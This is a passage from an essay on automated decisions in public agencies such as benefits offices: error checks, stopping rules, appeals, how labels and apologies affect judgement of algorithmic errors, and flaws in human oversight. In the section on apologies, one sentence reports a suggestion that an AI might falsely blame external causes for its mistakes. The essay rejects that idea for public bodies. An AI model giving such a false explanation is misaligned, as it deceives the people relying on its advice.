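Test results go out of date as rules, applicants and software change. GDS has an automated monitor that flags possible problems in live conversations for staff to review. This is useful but won't catch every kind of mistake, so an agency also needs to keep rechecking random samples of decisions. Ideally, the reviewers wouldn't know whether a person or a program made each one.

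Thorough error checks are expensive. SNAP's reviewers interview recipients again and spend more time on each case than the original official did. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate the cost at about $100 million a year. With around 45,000 cases reviewed in 2023, that is roughly $2,200 a case. The spending still looks worthwhile given $10.1 billion in payment errors.

The agency should decide before launch what result would make it suspend the system. In the earlier example, the limit was 7.6%. If a check of 500 eligible claims finds that the system wrongly refused 9%, the margin of error is about 2.5 points. The true rate could be as low as 6.5%, so the agency should check more claims. If a sample of 2,000 also gives 9%, the margin shrinks to about 1.25 points. Even the low end of the range, about 7.75%, is then above the limit, and the agency should suspend the system. If someone finds a specific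 fault, such as a rule that treats every loan as income, the agency shouldn't wait for statistics and can stop using that rule the same day.

A stopping rule also has to specify who will handle claims once the system is switched off. If the office has let most of its experienced clerks go, the remaining staff may no longer match the 8% error rate the office measured before the launch, and switching off the system could lead to more errors. The office would need to keep some staff in practice by giving them a share of the claims. Their results would also keep the human baseline up to date.

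Even a system within its limit will harm people. At 5%, the system in the example wrongly refuses 4,000 eligible claimants. The office knows this in advance, so it can budget for enough reviewers to handle their appeals. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends that agencies publish deadlines for such reviews. How well appeals work can also change which option is better. Suppose appeals correct half of the staff's 6,400 wrongful refusals, because claimants can talk to the person who made the decision, but only a tenth of the system's, because people find its refusals baffling. Then 3,600 of the system's wrongful refusals would remain, compared with 3,200 of the staff's, and the more accurate system would leave more people without money they are owed until the office fixed its appeals.

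Redress is harder to arrange when a system only gives information. According to DSIT's record, GOV.UK Chat makes no decisions, so there is nothing to appeal against. LITRG reminds users that they remain responsible for getting their tax right and suggests taking screenshots of the answers. Someone who believed the chatbot about the house could get an unexpected tax bill and a penalty. The tax would still be due, but the government could at least promise to waive the penalty for anyone who can show they relied on its chatbot.

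## Does the way a system is described change how its errors are judged?

A system that stays within its error limit will still wrongly refuse some people. How harshly people judge those refusals may depend partly on what the agency has said about the system. Researchers have tested how people react when an algorithm is described as new or long established, and when they are given praise for it, a warning about it or an apology for it. Several of these descriptions change people's reactions, though not always for reasons an honest agency could use.

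### When the algorithm is the usual choice

Most experiments on machine error concern work that people have traditionally done, so the algorithm is also the newer option. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested whether this affects how people judge its errors. In two studies with 1,199 Americans in total, they told some participants that humans were the conventional choice for a task and others that algorithms were. They described the conventional choice as the one that had done the job for ten years, that 85% of similar organisations used, and that the system depended on.

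In the first study, a state commission tested how a college screened its applicants. It gave either an admissions officer or an algorithm 100 old applications and asked which 30 students had failed to graduate. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of the 30. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how serious the mistakes were and how much continued use would concern them, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The second study had the same design, but the human or algorithm checked loudspeakers for a manufacturer and missed 12 of 30 faulty ones.

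| | Humans conventional: algorithm erred / human erred | Algorithms conventional: algorithm erred / human erred |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, admissions | 5.01 / 4.23 | 4.91 / 4.60 |
| Severity, loudspeakers | 5.36 / 4.68 | 5.16 / 4.93 |
| Still recommended for future use, admissions | 11% / 55% | 19% / 18% |
| Still recommended for future use, loudspeakers | 6% / 48% | 31% / 7% |

Making algorithms the conventional choice cut the gap in severity by more than half in both studies. In the admissions study, participants hardly became more forgiving of the algorithm, and about four-fifths of the change came from harsher ratings of the human, who was now the unusual choice. In the loudspeaker study, harsher ratings of the human and milder ratings of the algorithm contributed about equally. As people get used to an agency's algorithms, they may therefore mostly become less patient with its human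 staff rather than more tolerant of the algorithms' errors.

The effect on recommendations was larger. When humans were described as the conventional choice, about half of participants wanted to keep using humans after a human failed, but few wanted to keep using algorithms after an algorithm failed. When algorithms were described as conventional, that difference disappeared for admissions and reversed for loudspeakers. Even then, most people who saw the algorithm fail wanted to replace it with humans.

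Staying with the conventional choice can be sensible, because replacing it costs money and its wide use suggests it works. Participants also saw test results for only one of the two options, so they had to guess whether the other would do better. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions may have influenced the answers. They also changed three things at once (how long, how widely and how heavily organisations relied on the conventional choice), so the studies can't show which mattered. Neither study was preregistered.

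A college and a loudspeaker factory are also very different from a benefits office. Both mistakes were false negatives, failures to flag a weak applicant or a faulty product, so they resemble a wrongful payment more than a wrongful refusal. Participants still judged the algorithm more harshly, which is some evidence that the algorithmic penalty doesn't depend on a sympathetic victim.

A public body can use this finding only where the description is true. An agency launching its first fraud model can't claim long use, though a tax authority that has matched records by computer for decades can. Long use doesn't prove accuracy either, since Robodebt ran for four years while producing inaccurate debts.

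### Benefits, risks and the feeling of control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* describes a preregistered experiment in which 1,198 people in the UK read about tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each task, they read one of five versions, chosen at random. In one version, officials did the work. In another, AI did it or helped with it, and the text listed the benefits. The other three listed the benefits and each added one risk: the state could no longer manage without the AI, people could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it worked. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense of having lost control, both from 1 to 7.

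| What participants read | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, with benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, with benefits and dependence | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, with benefits and decisions that are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, with benefits and hidden workings | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point, but adding any of the risks more than cancelled that gain and greatly increased the sense of lost control. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI.

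The descriptions favored the AI over the officials. In them, the welfare officials took four to six weeks over a standard application and made inconsistent decisions, while the AI approved simple cases within a day and eliminated human bias. Part of the gain in trust may therefore come from reading about a government that works well. The question about control was also worded in terms of "anonymous forces" making decisions that affect people's lives, which is close to a literal description of a computer deciding a claim.

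The risk versions described a worse system, not just the same system in less favourable terms. In the welfare text about challenging decisions, for example, overwhelmed staff approved most of the AI's decisions without meaningful review, and the AI also handled the first appeal. Those are good reasons to trust a system less. The experiment shows that people care about these defects, but it does not show that an agency would lose trust by being frank about a system without them.

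The results for the welfare story, which matter to a benefits office, also differ from the averages. Describing the system's benefits raised trust by 0.67 points, and the increase in the sense of lost control fell just short of statistical significance. The texts about dependence and about challenging decisions did not significantly lower trust compared with officials, although both raised the sense of lost control by more than a point.

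None of the participants rated a particular mistake, so the experiment can't show whether praising a system beforehand makes people more forgiving of its errors. Praise could make them less forgiving, because someone who has read that a system eliminates human bias has more reason to feel deceived on learning that it flags one nationality more often than another.

### Learning about AI and working for it

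The study by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv that King's College London describes tested the effects of information and experience. Workers received the information in the paid task, where they read eight expert comments and rated how positive or negative each was. Some workers read comments about the future of AI, and others read comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, the workers gave their views on government AI in a survey that seemed unconnected.

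Those who had read mostly positive comments about AI had become more supportive, including people who started out sceptical. They were 12 percentage points more likely than those who had read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Mostly negative comments lowered support for that use by 8 points. Neither set of comments changed views much on sensitive decisions about individuals, such as parole.

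The university calls this material "factual information", but it consisted of experts' opinions and predictions, and seven of the eight comments leaned the same way. The study therefore shows that a one-sided selection of expert opinion can sway people in either direction. An agency could use such a selection equally well to explain a system or to hide its faults.

Among workers who read the positive comments, the most common choice for the most convincing was one about AI's accuracy (26%). Only 7% chose the comment that emotion and tiredness make human judgements less consistent. An agency with good error figures may therefore persuade more people by publishing them than by emphasising its clerks' weaknesses.

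The algorithmic boss lowered workers' job satisfaction and effort but didn't change their views on government AI, even among those it had turned down for a better-paid task. This doesn't contradict Tariq and colleagues, whose participants learned that algorithms were normal for the task they were judging, whereas these workers had only brief experience with one algorithm in an unrelated job. Years of dealing with an automated benefits office might affect people's views more.

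### Labels and stated error rates

An agency also has to decide what to call its system. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, examine whether such terms affect how people evaluate automated decisions. They also raise this as a problem for replicating research, because if the word matters, an experiment about "an algorithm" may not give the same result as one about "AI". The experiments on machine error use both words, along with "computer program", "statistical model" and "chatbot", so some of the differences in their results could come from the wording.

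People can learn little about how a system works from its label. "AI" can mean a neural network or a few fixed rules, and an agency might choose "computer program" because it sounds dull and safe. A description of what the system does would be more informative. Robodebt's recipients would have learned far more from "We divide your yearly income by 26 and compare the result with what you reported each fortnight" than from "algorithm" or "data matching", and anyone with irregular earnings could have spotted the flaw.

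There is little evidence on whether stating an error rate in advance changes how people judge a system's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research showing that people's reliance on a tool depends on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe. But that research concerns people who use a tool, not people whose claims it decides.

The results of experiments on public attitudes are mixed. When Bansak and Paulson stated the error rates, people treated errors by algorithms and humans much alike. But vaguer statements about accuracy did little to reassure participants in studies by Bambauer and Risch and by Longoni and colleagues.

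Stating an error rate would probably help most if the rate were specific to the system and given alongside the staff's rate. Someone who knows that a program wrongly refuses 5 in 100 eligible applicants, where clerks wrongly refused 8, has less reason to treat one refusal as proof that the program is broken, though she may still be angry about her own case. Researchers could test this by giving people the same story of a wrongful refusal and telling only half of them the two rates beforehand.

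There is a good case for publishing the figures even if they don't soften anyone's reaction, because claimants deciding whether an appeal is worth the trouble need to know how often refusals are wrong.

### What a promise of human oversight implies

Many agencies reassure people by promising that an official will check the system's decisions. This seems to work, at least before anything goes wrong. In Longoni and colleagues' study, people expected extra mistakes from an algorithm, but not when an official had the final say.

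Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that officials often can't do what such a promise implies. Green reviewed 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and guidelines. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, a restriction an agency can get around by having someone sign off each result. Fourteen stressed that officials must be free to use their own judgement. The other seven called for "meaningful" oversight, which they didn't define precisely but which generally meant that reviewers should be able to overrule the system, understand it and weigh other evidence.

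Green finds little support for any of these hopes. American judges can overrule risk scores, but they have often done so to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining a recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. People also tend to defer to machines (automation bias), even after training and explicit instructions to check. London police believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were.

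Staff who are asked to catch an algorithm's mistakes find it difficult partly because their agency adopted the algorithm for predicting better than they do.

Newer evidence supports this. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public identified aircraft in pictures with the help of a decision aid. They followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and rejected correct advice in 45%. Cadets at the US Military Academy rejected correct advice about as often. Those shares depend partly on how often the advice was right, and identifying aircraft is very different from assessing benefit claims. Still, the results are a reason not to treat frequent overrides as a sign that oversight works.

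In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) studied a task closer to an official's work. Education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately inaccurate score, which the researchers attributed to either a human or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected scores were 22% further from the objective rating if they thought the original came from an AI rather than a human. The "AI" label may therefore make the public angrier about a wrongful refusal while making a reviewer less likely to fully correct it. An agency could address this by telling claimants, but not the reviewer, that a program made the decision.

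Human oversight sometimes works. Green acknowledges the case examined in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Green also thinks better designs could help, such as having reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. A claimant may also value a chance to explain herself to a person even if that person catches few errors, but then the agency should promise her a hearing without presenting it as a safeguard against mistakes.

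Green also objects that after a failure, the promise of a human check can become a reason to blame the human. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" for staff to review. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, even though he had said that the system, used alone, was wrong 96% of the time.

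Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that it improves decisions and that the proposed oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval. An agency could test the oversight by slipping known errors into reviewers' ordinary caseload and counting how many they catch, much as Goulas and colleagues did. If reviewers catch 30 in 100, the agency can report that rate, and the statement that "every decision is checked by an official" may then be less reassuring.

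### Apologising for a machine

An agency may want to apologise after a mistake, but research on how to do this mostly concerns chatbots, robots and advice tools. The findings conflict on whether admitting fault helps.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary, describes two experiments in which people estimated weights or scored attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser was accurate at first and then made an obvious mistake. The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). Even after an apology for the mistake, reliance fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. When estimating weights, people returned to the AI's advice more readily if it blamed something external, such as a lack of similar images in its data, than if it admitted its own limitations.

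In other studies, people responded better to machines that accepted blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people rated AI agents that apologised sincerely and took the blame as more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises experiments with robots in which accepting fault worked better than denying it, and denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. These studies measure different things, and someone can like an apologetic machine without taking its advice again. The first study's sample is also very small.

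For a public body, the distinction between internal and external causes is misleading, because even when the data is external to the software, the agency usually chose the data, bought the software and decided to use it. "The system had not seen payslips like yours" is an honest explanation only if the agency adds that it should have tested the system on such payslips. According to OwnYourAI, the researchers suggest that falsely blaming external factors might be acceptable in some situations, such as keeping users of a navigation aid calm. A benefits office has no such excuse, because a claimant who believes a false explanation may not appeal, or may correct the wrong thing when she does.

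Explanations seem to be welcome as well as useful. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Fowler, Gill and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to compare chatbots' apologies, and participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error to routine ones.

An official should make the apology. *beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots only echo what people say when they are sorry, and probably aren't the kind of agents that can apologise. A letter of apology from the software also leaves it unclear who will fix the problem.

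In the robot studies in *WSM-Aware HRI*, apologies, explanations and promises also restored less trust as failures accumulated, and breaking a promise lost more trust than using a simpler apology. Promising that an error will never happen again is therefore unwise when everyone expects the system to keep making some mistakes.

### Descriptions that stay true after a mistake

Almost any description of a system will influence people. That influence is informative if it helps them judge how likely a decision is to be wrong and what they can do about it. A description becomes manipulative when it works only because people draw a false conclusion from it, even if every word is accurate. For example, an agency manipulates people if it tells them that "most councils already use this software" in the hope that they will take this as proof of accuracy, when it knows that nobody has measured the errors.

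A practical test is whether the agency could repeat the same sentence to someone the system has just wrongly refused. The figures in this table are invented.

| Tempting description | Why it fails after a mistake | Description that stays true |
|---|---|---|
| "Accurate and free of human bias" | One wrongful refusal seems to disprove it | "It wrongly refuses about 5 in 100 eligible applicants. Our staff wrongly refused 8." |
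| "A human is always in control" | The official may have approved the refusal without reading the file | "Officials reread 2,000 refusals last year and reversed 150." |
| "You can appeal at any time" | The appeal may take months or go back to the same software | "Someone who hasn't seen the first decision will answer within 20 working days." |
| "We have fixed the problem" | Nobody may have looked for other victims | "We have switched off the rule and are rechecking the 12,000 claims it affected." |

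Before launch, an agency should also say which decisions the system makes, what information it uses, what mistakes it is most likely to make and what would lead the agency to switch it off. The agency should measure errors by staff and software in the same way, or the comparison will mislead people even if the rest is carefully worded. If testing shows that people with irregular earnings are much more likely to be wrongly refused, the agency should tell them so rather than rely on the average.

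Publishing such details could reduce trust, but an agency shouldn't try to win more trust than its system deserves. It is reasonable for people to be put off by a warning that nobody can explain the system's decisions. The agency can respond by making the decisions explainable and then drop the warning.

After an error, the people it harmed need to hear what went wrong, what the agency will pay or restore and when, and which official is responsible. Everyone else needs to know how many cases the fault affected and whether the error rate is still within the published limit. If the agency doesn't yet know, it should say so and give a date for the answer.

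It should also say whether other systems share the fault. In Longoni and colleagues' research, telling people that different states' algorithms have little in common weakened transference. An agency can fairly say so if the systems really are different. If a neighbouring agency runs the same product with the same rule, its claimants need to know, even though they will trust that agency less as a result.
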